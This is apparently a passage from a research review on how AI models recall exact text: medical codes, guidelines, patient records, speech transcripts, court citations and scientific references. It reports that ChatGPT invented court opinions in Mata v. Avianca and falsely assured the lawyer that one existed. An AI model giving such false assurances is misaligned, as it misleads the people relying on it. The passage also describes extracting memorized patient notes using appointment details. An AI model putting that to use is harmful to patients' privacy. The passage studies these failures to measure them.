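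The evidence favors a combination of the two readings. Models invent cases much less often than they did in 2023, although not every release has improved, and errors about obscure cases and about what a case decided are probably falling more slowly. None of these case-law tests includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 almost never invented Thai statute sections, so it would be surprising if it often invented famous US cases. District court decisions are a harder test, and Dahl and colleagues have published their questions, so anyone with access to the new models could run it.

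## Studies of medical codes, references and patient records

Billing codes, drug labels and clinical guidelines are public, so a model may have learned them in training, but a particular patient's chart is private and normally isn't in the training data. If someone asks for a named patient's current warfarin dose, a model that can't look up the chart can decline or make up a number. A larger model would do no better, because the dose wasn't in its training data either.

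Developers have trained some models on patient records. Those models may be able to reproduce information from the records, but they may also expose private information. Clinicians can also use models to write parts of the chart, so a model's error may become part of the official record.

### Recalling medical codes

Hospitals label each diagnosis and procedure with a short code for billing, statistics and research. These codes are a good test of exact recall because one wrong character can change the meaning. In ICD-10-CM, the US version of an international list of diagnoses, M25.562 is pain in the left knee and M25.561 is pain in the right.

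Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected the codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used over 12 months. They gave four families of models each code's official description and asked for the code. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, a list of procedures. The table shows the share of codes that the best and worst models got exactly right in December 2023. The "common codes" are a sample of 200 codes from each list, weighted toward those the hospitals used most.

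| List | Codes tested | GPT-4, all codes | GPT-4, common codes | Llama 2 70B, all codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 7,697 | 45.9% | 78.5% | 1.2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 33.9% | 75.5% | 1.5% |
| CPT | 3,673 | 49.8% | 83.5% | 2.6% |

The theory of rare facts predicts the gap between common codes and all codes. Half of the ICD-10-CM codes appeared nine times or fewer in a year of Mount Sinai's records, and these codes are presumably rare in training text too. Two physicians checked whether wrong codes in the common sample meant the same thing as the right ones. Counting the equivalent codes as correct raised GPT-4's ICD-10-CM score only from 75.5% to 78%.

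On the full ICD-10-CM list, about 12% of GPT-4's answers were codes that do not exist, and about 54% were real codes but the wrong ones. Software that checks only whether a code exists would therefore miss most of the errors. The wrong codes most often matched the right one in the first three characters, which give the general category, and differed in the later characters, which add detail. Soroush and colleagues partly blame tokenization, which splits a code into pieces without regard to what each character means.

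These results are now dated, and the task was artificial even then, since a human coder would look the code up. Human coders also make mistakes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* cites error rates as high as 20%, though those coders were reading whole charts, which is harder than matching a description to its code. Results for models also depend heavily on which codes are tested. *AI integration in nephrology* reports 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0 on kidney-related ICD-10 codes, a much smaller set than all the codes a large hospital system bills for.

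A more recent test suggests that the problem lasted well beyond GPT-4. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 match phrases from clinical text to identifiers in SNOMED CT, a large catalog of medical concepts. Without retrieval, 18% to 54% of the identifiers they produced were invalid, depending on the model and setup. With retrieval, the figure for GPT-5.2 was 0%. Neither model is among the best of late 2026. SNOMED CT identifiers are long numbers that rarely appear in ordinary writing, so these rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4's on billing codes.

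The most troublesome phrases were mostly abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as WBC (white blood cells) and MCV (the average size of red blood cells). These are among the most common terms in medical notes, but doctors have no reason to write the identifiers beside them. A term can therefore appear very often in a model's training data and still give the model little chance to learn its identifier.

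SNOMED CT identifiers offer partial protection against this because the last digit is a check digit, which software can recompute from the others. In most setups, the check digit was wrong in over 99% of the invented identifiers, so a program could reject nearly all of them without consulting the catalog. A random last digit would be wrong only 90% of the time, so many of the invented identifiers may have been real ones with a digit or two changed, which is the kind of error check digits are designed to catch. Statute numbers and case citations have no check digits.

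A check digit can't catch a valid code for the wrong condition. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a model that misread a hemoglobin result, which measures the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, as hemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and gave the patient a diabetes code. The code was real and correctly formatted, and the patient's information was in the model's input. Giving models a list of real codes does reduce the number they invent. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose from codes that a search engine had retrieved for 437 Brazilian clinical expressions, and most of them almost never invented one. Choosing the right code was harder, and only ten models had an F1 score above 0.85.

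### Guidelines and medical references

Clinical guidelines are much longer than codes, and a doctor may need a passage's exact wording, for example to see whether a drug is "recommended" or only "may be considered". Li, Qian and colleagues (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025) tested how much of this text models reproduce. They gave a model 50 tokens from a guideline, let it write up to 500 more, and counted the output as a success if at least 30 consecutive tokens matched the source.

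Llama 2 7B succeeded 1.2% of the time. Meditron-7B, the same model with further training on medical text, reached 10.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Meditron reached 21.8%. For full-text research articles, Meditron-7B reached only 0.25%. More training on guidelines made them easier to recall, but 30 tokens is about one sentence, so even the larger model was far from reciting a whole guideline. These models are also old and fairly small.

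The text Meditron-7B had memorized was often useless. Li and colleagues read 400 of its 50-token matches from the guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer that WikiDoc, a medical website, is an educational tool. Such boilerplate is the most repeated text on a medical website. Other matches included drug instructions and side effects.

People usually ask a model a medical question and look at the sources it offers, rather than ask it to recite a guideline. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested those sources with SourceCheckup, a system that pairs each statement in an answer with the sources the model cited and checks whether they support it. They put 800 common medical questions to seven models, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors independently assessed some of the results.

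Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If these statements were scattered at random, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. More than half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so the failures probably cluster, and a reader who finds one unsupported statement should be more suspicious of the rest of the answer.

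An unsupported statement may still be true. For example, a model might generate the correct statement that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, but link to a page about headaches. That is a smaller problem for the patient than a false statement, but the reader can't use the citation to check the claim. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may cite better sources.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. A trial in adults may fully support a statement about a dose but be a dangerous basis for treating a child. SourceCheckup tests whether sources support the claims they are cited for. Fabricated references have also turned up in published biomedical papers, but counting them only measures whether sources exist.

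### Models trained on patient records

A model trained on patient records can learn parts of them word for word. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals to suggest diagnoses. On records it had not seen, its first suggestion was correct in 54.8% of cases, up from 48.6%. But across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. The researchers confirmed each one against the original notes.

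The researchers had left identifying details in the records to see how much would leak. Removing them beforehand would reduce the leakage but not eliminate it. In a sample of 200 outputs, they found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive items, such as a history of alcohol abuse.

In a related model, Med-Llama-3, memorization had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while its diagnoses were still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when 7.5% of outputs contained a 30-token match. By the tenth pass, 11.6% did, and accuracy had fallen. Stopping at the seventh pass would therefore have avoided some memorization without reducing accuracy, but stopping early enough to avoid most of it would have made the model less accurate.

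*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test of what someone who knows ordinary facts about a patient could get out of a model. The researchers continued the training of Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes contained real names, and the researchers included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then prompted the model to write a note about a particular patient, varying how much information they gave it.

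When the prompt contained only facts such as age, marital status and occupation, 4.8% of the generated note was copied from that patient's records. The biggest increase came when the prompt contained the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and location). With those, 95.9% of the generated notes included at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes. When the prompt also included the reason for the visit and the history of the illness, 85.6% of the generated note was copied.

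The generated notes were composites, so the model could not reliably serve as a patient record. Notes with copied text drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, and 28.7% of the continuous copied stretches combined text from more than one. A note dated to a 2025 visit could therefore combine a blood pressure from 2021 with a medication list from 2024. It would describe a visit that never took place, even though every phrase in it was genuine.

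Much of the copied text also contained little information about the patient. About 36% was standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain", and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes. When a generated note correctly reports no chest pain, the model may be repeating a template that happens to be true of the patient.

Ronaghi and colleagues also checked whether the notes revealed diagnoses, even in paraphrase. With the appointment details, the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To check whether the model was just guessing well, they ran the same test on similar patients whose notes it had never seen, and the average score across six diagnoses was 0.22 lower. When a generated note indicated that a patient in the training data had HIV, it was always correct. For depression, it was correct only 67% of the time, in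 a group where 47% of patients had the condition. A model can therefore seriously threaten patients' privacy and still be an unreliable source on some of their diagnoses.

Models trained on coded data instead of free text have so far seemed to leak less. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, which learns from sequences of diagnoses, lab tests and drugs, and predicts how a patient's record continues. Given only demographic details, it flagged no sensitive diagnoses. Given the first 50 codes of a record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions. It was right about 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

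Some of those correct answers probably came from general medical knowledge rather than memory of a particular patient. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts when the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues test for memorization by changing a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and running the prompt again. If a small change makes the model much less likely to repeat the prediction, it has probably memorized an individual.

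EHRMamba2 would also be a poor substitute for the records it was trained on. Its most accurate continuations were mostly routine lab tests with normal results, and it produced rare codes less often than they occur in real records. Unusual entries, such as a reaction to an anesthetic twenty years ago, are the most valuable part of a chart.

### Why exact recall conflicts with privacy

A patient record system is useful if it returns the right entry when a doctor supplies a name and a date. A model that can do this from its weights can also leak the entry to anyone else who supplies the same details. Ronaghi and colleagues recovered real notes using appointment details that a clinic's receptionist would type to open a chart, and that a family member or a billing clerk may also know.

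A hospital database can require a password, limit a receptionist to the appointment page and log every access, and staff can correct an entry in one place. A model's weights have no such controls. Software around the model can refuse some requests, but anyone who gets past the refusal or obtains a copy of the weights can try to extract any patient text they contain.

The usual privacy protections work by making recall worse. Removing duplicate text should help, because clinicians often copy passages from one note into the next. In the family-practice notes, 37.5% of the copied stretches that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Differential privacy goes further by limiting recall of any single example, but a store of records must recall each one accurately. Developers can avoid this conflict between privacy and recall by leaving the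 chart in the database and giving a model only the pages that an authorized user has opened.

### Speech software that adds to what people said

A model that writes patient charts poses a different problem because it has a source but may depart from it. Software that drafts a note from a conversation usually starts with a transcript, and any errors in the transcript can carry over into everything based on it.

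In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed each recording twice in the spring of 2023. Because invented passages tended to differ between runs, they checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and were longer than the real speech.

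In 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added words that nobody said. The transcripts were often accurate until the added words. One speaker described telling his wife that there was nothing wrong with him, and Whisper added "you got quite a handicap". About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a false health condition. The researchers warned that in a patient's notes, the invented text could be a list of drugs that no one had prescribed.

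Whisper added text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for speakers without it (1.2%), and longer pauses seem to be part of the reason. When there is little speech to transcribe, the model may continue with text that is merely plausible. A medical appointment has many such pauses, while the doctor types or listens to the patient's chest.

OpenAI's later updates reduced the number of recordings that produced invented text to 12 of the 187 by December 2023. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was biased against Whisper because they had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed, and another system might fail on different ones.

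Other systems have failed in newer tests. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several recent speech models on noise, for which the correct transcript is blank. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, trained to recognize uncertain audio, did so for 4.5%.

Rates like these depend greatly on the sounds chosen. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) studied how the type and length of a sound affect what Whisper writes. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), they found that the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of sounds without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured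 86.9% for the same version on a different collection of sounds. None of these figures is an error rate for medical appointments, where most of the audio is speech.

### Inventions and omissions

A transcript or note can also leave out something a person said. Koenecke and colleagues could not have found such omissions, because they examined only transcripts that were longer than the speech. Omissions can be more dangerous than additions. A false penicillin allergy in a record may lead a doctor to choose a less suitable antibiotic, but a record that omits a real allergy may lead to a prescription that kills the patient. Omissions are also harder to spot, because they leave no strange sentence for a reader to question.

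Reducing inventions can increase omissions. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity in a way that cut the invention rate on their collection from 86.9% to 27.3% but made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate. A system that more readily treats faint sounds as noise will sometimes drop a quiet patient's answer. An evaluation of AI-written notes therefore has to count inventions and omissions separately, judge how serious each one is, and apply the same rules to notes that clinicians write.

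A model can alter a record even when it has the correct text to copy. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) instructed several models to copy a doctor's note word for word into one field of a form. A DeepSeek model and the tiny Gemma 3 270M frequently summarized or edited the note instead, while Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-4 consistently followed the instruction. Ordinary software can copy a file perfectly, so there is little reason to use a model for this.

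### How an invented allergy becomes part of the chart

Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether she has any allergies. She says, "None that I know of," and the doctor types for ten seconds. During the pause, the speech software transcribes "Penicillin gives me a rash," which she never said. A second model turns the transcript into a draft note with the line "Allergies: penicillin (rash)". The doctor has a full waiting room and reads only the assessment and plan before signing.

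The line about the allergy in the patient's chart now has a named author, a date and a signature. By ISO's standards for records, it looks authentic, and its integrity is intact because no one has altered it since. It fails only on reliability, because the patient never reported the allergy, and nothing in the chart shows this.

On June 12, the patient sees another doctor in the practice. The software copies the allergy list into the new note and adds "last reviewed June 12". In November she goes to the hospital with pneumonia. The admitting doctor finds the allergy in two notes by two doctors, which looks like confirmation, and avoids penicillin. When she leaves, a model writes a discharge summary that includes the allergy. If the hospital checks the summary against the chart, it will find that the model summarized the chart correctly.

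By then the error is in at least four documents, even if no model has added further errors by rewording it. The only direct evidence against it is the recording from March, which the practice may have deleted. The patient could still correct the record if someone asked her an open question about allergies. If a nurse instead reads the list aloud and asks whether it is still accurate, the patient may assume that the doctors know something she doesn't.

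An invented dose could spread in the same way, but it might do harm sooner. If the March note listed 50 milligrams of a drug when she takes 5, the next doctor to renew the prescription could order ten times the right amount. A pharmacist might notice if 50 milligrams is an unusual dose for that drug, but the prescription will look fine if that is a normal dose for other patients.

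## Fabricated citations found in court filings and scientific papers

A citation that a model invents does little harm until someone puts it in a document and relies on it. Court decisions and published papers show that this happens, but they are poor evidence of how often models invent citations, because they don't include the errors people caught before filing or publication. For scientific papers, researchers can at least calculate the share of references that are false. Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, so for courts there are counts but no rates.

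### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because he had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes what happened next.

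Schwartz had practiced for about 30 years, by his own account only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription had limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine". When he asked it to argue his point, it wrote a general discussion without any cases. His next requests, for case law, specific holdings and more cases, assumed that courts had ruled his way, and ChatGPT generated descriptions of decisions that did not exist.

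Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief in March 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. The court searched and could not find them either, so it ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.

Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and asked it for the opinions it had invented. LoDuca then filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, six of which did not exist. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, that ChatGPT had generated the false copies too. LoDuca told the court he could not locate the ninth decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. A real Supreme Court decision has that name, but it has a different citation and does not discuss the bankruptcy question.

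The invented opinion in *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* has a docket number and a reporter citation that belong to other cases. It lists a panel of three real judges, one of whom sat on a different appeals court. The opinion starts with a claim for the wrongful death of George Varghese, switches to a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion. It cites other nonexistent cases and irrelevant real ones, and attributes an invented quotation to a real Supreme Court decision. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

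Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main US legal research services. This reply did not verify the case, because the same model had produced both. Schwartz already had better evidence, since he had searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He first wrote, in *Affidavit* (Schwartz, 2023), that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that it had misled him before he filed. He later said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the case was fake.

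Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. The court also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

### Counting court decisions

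Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started his database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. He normally includes a case when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which a party alleged AI use that nobody confirmed, but he excludes false citations that no judge wrote about.

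Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin listed 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and found 2,184, and Robert gives 2,334 for late November.

Charlotin's quarterly counts are a better guide to the trend than the running total, which can only go up. They fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. He largely credits better models and tools, which fits the controlled tests in which newer models usually invented fewer cases than the first versions of ChatGPT. But he will presumably find more decisions from the recent quarters,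 and judges may write less often about a problem that has become familiar.

If the fall is real, it is even larger relative to lawyers' use of AI, which is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Either the tools have become much safer or people are checking their output more carefully, but the counts don't show which.

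About 59% of the 1,492 US entries in October involved people representing themselves, and about 39% involved lawyers. The number involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, and many others record a warning or an order to explain. The database's total of 2,184 entries is therefore not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

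Small firms appear most often in these cases. Stanford CIS, a law school research center, reviewed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that half of the firms were solo practices and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less access to paid databases, as Schwartz's firm did, or fewer colleagues to check a draft. They may also file more of the kinds of documents in which these errors occur.

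Some of the errors are in decisions by judges and arbitrators. In January 2026 Charlotin recorded four fabricated cases in an order by a judge in Andhra Pradesh, India. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*, suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry for that case lists both the prosecutor and the judge. US judges often sign orders that one side's lawyer has drafted, so a false citation can pass from the draft into a ruling without the judge using an AI tool.

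Fabricated citations in court orders matter more than their small number suggests, because an order decides the case and becomes part of the authoritative record. Later readers have less reason to doubt an order than opposing lawyers have to attack a brief.

Macintosh Zheng (2026) counted every publicly available Canadian decision that flagged invented cases. Between January 1, 2024 and March 10, 2026, courts and tribunals identified at least 211 invented cases in 111 decisions. By June 2026, Law360 Canada had counted 177 decisions involving invented cases or other misuse of AI. Of these, 151 involved invented cases, and in 60 of the 177 the judge or tribunal imposed no consequence. Lack of access is a weaker excuse in Canada than it was for Schwartz, because CanLII, a free public database, covers most Canadian court opinions.

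The Canadian total also depends on what is counted. The same evidence amounts to 211 fake cases or 111 decisions, and Charlotin counts decisions. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, but that total includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

### Real decisions with false quotations

Some filings cite real decisions but attribute invented quotations to them, so checking only that the decisions exist does not catch the error. One example is a filing in *Geddes v. LoanCare*, which a federal court in California decided in April 2026. Charlotin's entry for the case lists two false quotations from case law and no fabricated cases. The court fined the lawyer $1,000 and referred the matter to the bar.

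*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who found out that the quotations in his filing did not exist and submitted a correction. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. In effect, this turned a misquotation into a misstatement, which is harder to catch because there are no exact words to search for. The lawyer led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The judge made him pay $2,500 himself but did not sanction the firm, which already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff.

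A court in Oregon objected to a similar repair in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that depended on them, and the court called this a coverup. Removing a false citation leaves the claim it supported unverified, so someone still has to check it.

In October 2026, Demir reported that 933 of the database's 2,203 matters, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. That figure includes many filings that also cited invented cases. The true share is probably higher, because judges notice at once when they can't find a case but may not read a real one closely enough to see that it doesn't support the claim.

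### Excess references in scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to study because software can check their reference lists in bulk. But people made mistakes in references long before language models. Authors misspell titles, software misreads files, and some genuine works are missing from every catalogue, so a reference that nobody can find is not necessarily invented.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how much the share of unfindable references has grown. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and PubMed Central holds peer-reviewed articles.

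Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A small language model then filtered out non-academic items, such as news articles, and the researchers cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again. That left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any title with a clear record there or consistent signs that several papers had cited it.

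The share that still had no match was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and the excess as hallucination. They use a regression to estimate it, but the idea is a subtraction:

$$\text{hallucinated share} \approx u_t - u_0$$

Here u_t is the share of an archive's references with no match in month t, and u_0 is that share before language models. If u_0 is 1.0% and u_t is 1.4%, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The method does not identify which 4,000 of the 14,000 unmatched references a model invented.

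| Archive | Main subjects | Hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, about one reference in 52, but PubMed Central has the most hallucinated references because it is much larger. Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 hallucinated references across all four archives for 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December.

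The estimate may well be too low, because the software checks only titles. It counts a reference with a real title as genuine even if the reference lists the wrong authors or the paper does not support the claim. But the excess also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 2022. For example, very recent papers may be missing from the catalogues, though the Google Scholar search should find many of them. The evidence that language models are the main cause is fairly good. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers.

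The steepest rise in false references began in mid-2024, when models were getting better. A rising share of false references doesn't show that models are getting worse, because growing use can easily outweigh improvement. Suppose models provide 1% of all references and invent a fifth of those, so that 0.2% of all references are invented. If models later provide 10% and invent only one in 25, the share doubles to 0.4%, although each reference from a model is only a fifth as likely to be invented.

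Most affected papers have only a few false references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This makes the errors harder to find, because a reviewer who checks five references out of fifty will usually miss a single fabricated one. Zhao and colleagues also found that when invented references name a real scientist, they tend to name a prominent one, as one would expect if famous names appear most often in the model's training data.

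Moderators and reviewers catch only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators, whose job does not include checking references. They also found the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. In those papers, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review and editing. This figure leaves out preprints that never reached a journal in PubMed Central, so it doesn't measure how many papers with hallucinated references reviewers rejected.

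Topaz and colleagues (2026) found fabricated references in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold increase. Zhao and colleagues' estimates are much higher, since the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50, in every archive. A stricter definition of a fabricated reference or a different selection of papers would produce a lower number. Both studies found a large increase, but the true size of the problem remains uncertain by a factor of five or more.

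### What the counts leave out

The 376 court decisions from the third quarter of 2026 could reflect a high error rate or a tiny one, depending on how many filings people used AI for. If they used it for 40,000 filings in the relevant period, nearly 1% led to one of these decisions. If they used it for 4 million, about one in 10,000 did. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered", and he is right relative to the courts' workload. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, cites 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025, while the database had only about 720 federal cases in June 2026. But most filings in those 633,000 cases may have been prepared without AI, so the comparison doesn't give an error rate for AI-assisted filings.

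The entries also include only errors that someone noticed and a judge then wrote about. A false citation is more likely to be noticed if the other side has a lawyer with time to check it. In an uncontested case, perhaps nobody checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes this point, and its figures show that even the known cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Charlotin covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get, so the large US share is not evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

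The entries also usually don't identify the model. Of the 587 entries for US lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Among the 117 that name one, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mention Claude. These counts don't rank the tools by reliability, because ChatGPT has more users. Even entries that name ChatGPT seldom show which version the person used, and the decision can come months after the filing. A ruling from late 2026 may concern a model that was already old when someone used it.

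Most entries also don't record whether the tool had searched for the cases or answered from its weights. Between 30 and 40 of the named tools are products sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel, which can look up documents. In Britain, a prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court in 2026. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The filings therefore can't be used to test closed-book recall, and they shouldn't all be blamed on a model's memory.

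The scientific data have a better denominator but some of the same gaps. Zhao and colleagues know how many references they checked, but not how many of those a model suggested, which models were used, or how many false suggestions the papers' authors deleted before anyone else saw them.

### How false citations enter databases and catalogues

Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order as an exhibit, watermarked to warn readers not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis added its full text to their databases along with the order and turned its citations into links. Within a few days they replaced the text with a disclaimer and an image of the opinion that users could not search or click. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz's firm mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, which they corrected themselves.

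Both services now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations, and they try not to link those citations to anything. This is hard because an invented case often has the volume and page number of a real one. Both services have occasionally linked a fake name to the unrelated case at that page, which makes the fake look genuine to anyone who doesn't click the link.

So far the precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but UNC Law Library found only one that had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. But *Varghese* is the most famous fake case, and every service knows about it. The greater risk is an invented case in a judge's order that nobody challenges. The order would enter the database without a warning. A careful lawyer could later quote and cite this real decision accurately and still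 repeat a rule that came from an invented case.

Scientific catalogues are less protected against invented references. Google Scholar lists some works it has no copy of, only because other papers cite them. This is useful for old books and obscure reports, but an invented reference can also get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. A researcher who looks up a doubtful title may find such an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

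The same entries can weaken the method Zhao and colleagues used to find them. Its last step accepts a title if several papers appear to have cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors copy will pass as real. Developers also train models on many of these open-access papers. Once an invented title has appeared in enough reference lists, a later model may reproduce it from its training data, as it would a real title, instead of inventing it again.

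## Changes over time in the law, in the model and in copied text

A model can reproduce a statute word for word and still mislead the reader, because the legislature may have amended it since the model was trained (drift of the record). The developer may also replace the model, so the same question can get a different answer even if the law hasn't changed (drift of the model). When people use a model to edit or reformat a document, each pass can alter the text a little. These problems need different remedies. For example, a newer model may reflect newer law, but switching to it makes last year's answer harder to reproduce.

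### When the law changes

Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each section of law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions, as it stood on the date of the decision, with its text on September 1, 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, the legislature had since amended or repealed at least one cited section. The figure was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialized appeal court whose decisions start in 2016. Old cases account for only part of this, since half of the decisions from the 2010s cited a section that changed within five years.

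These percentages overstate how much the law has changed, because a whole decision counts as changed if even one section was amended. Of the test questions the researchers built from such decisions, 71% involve changed law, but 65% of the individual citations are still current. The audit also counts amendments that only tidy up the wording.

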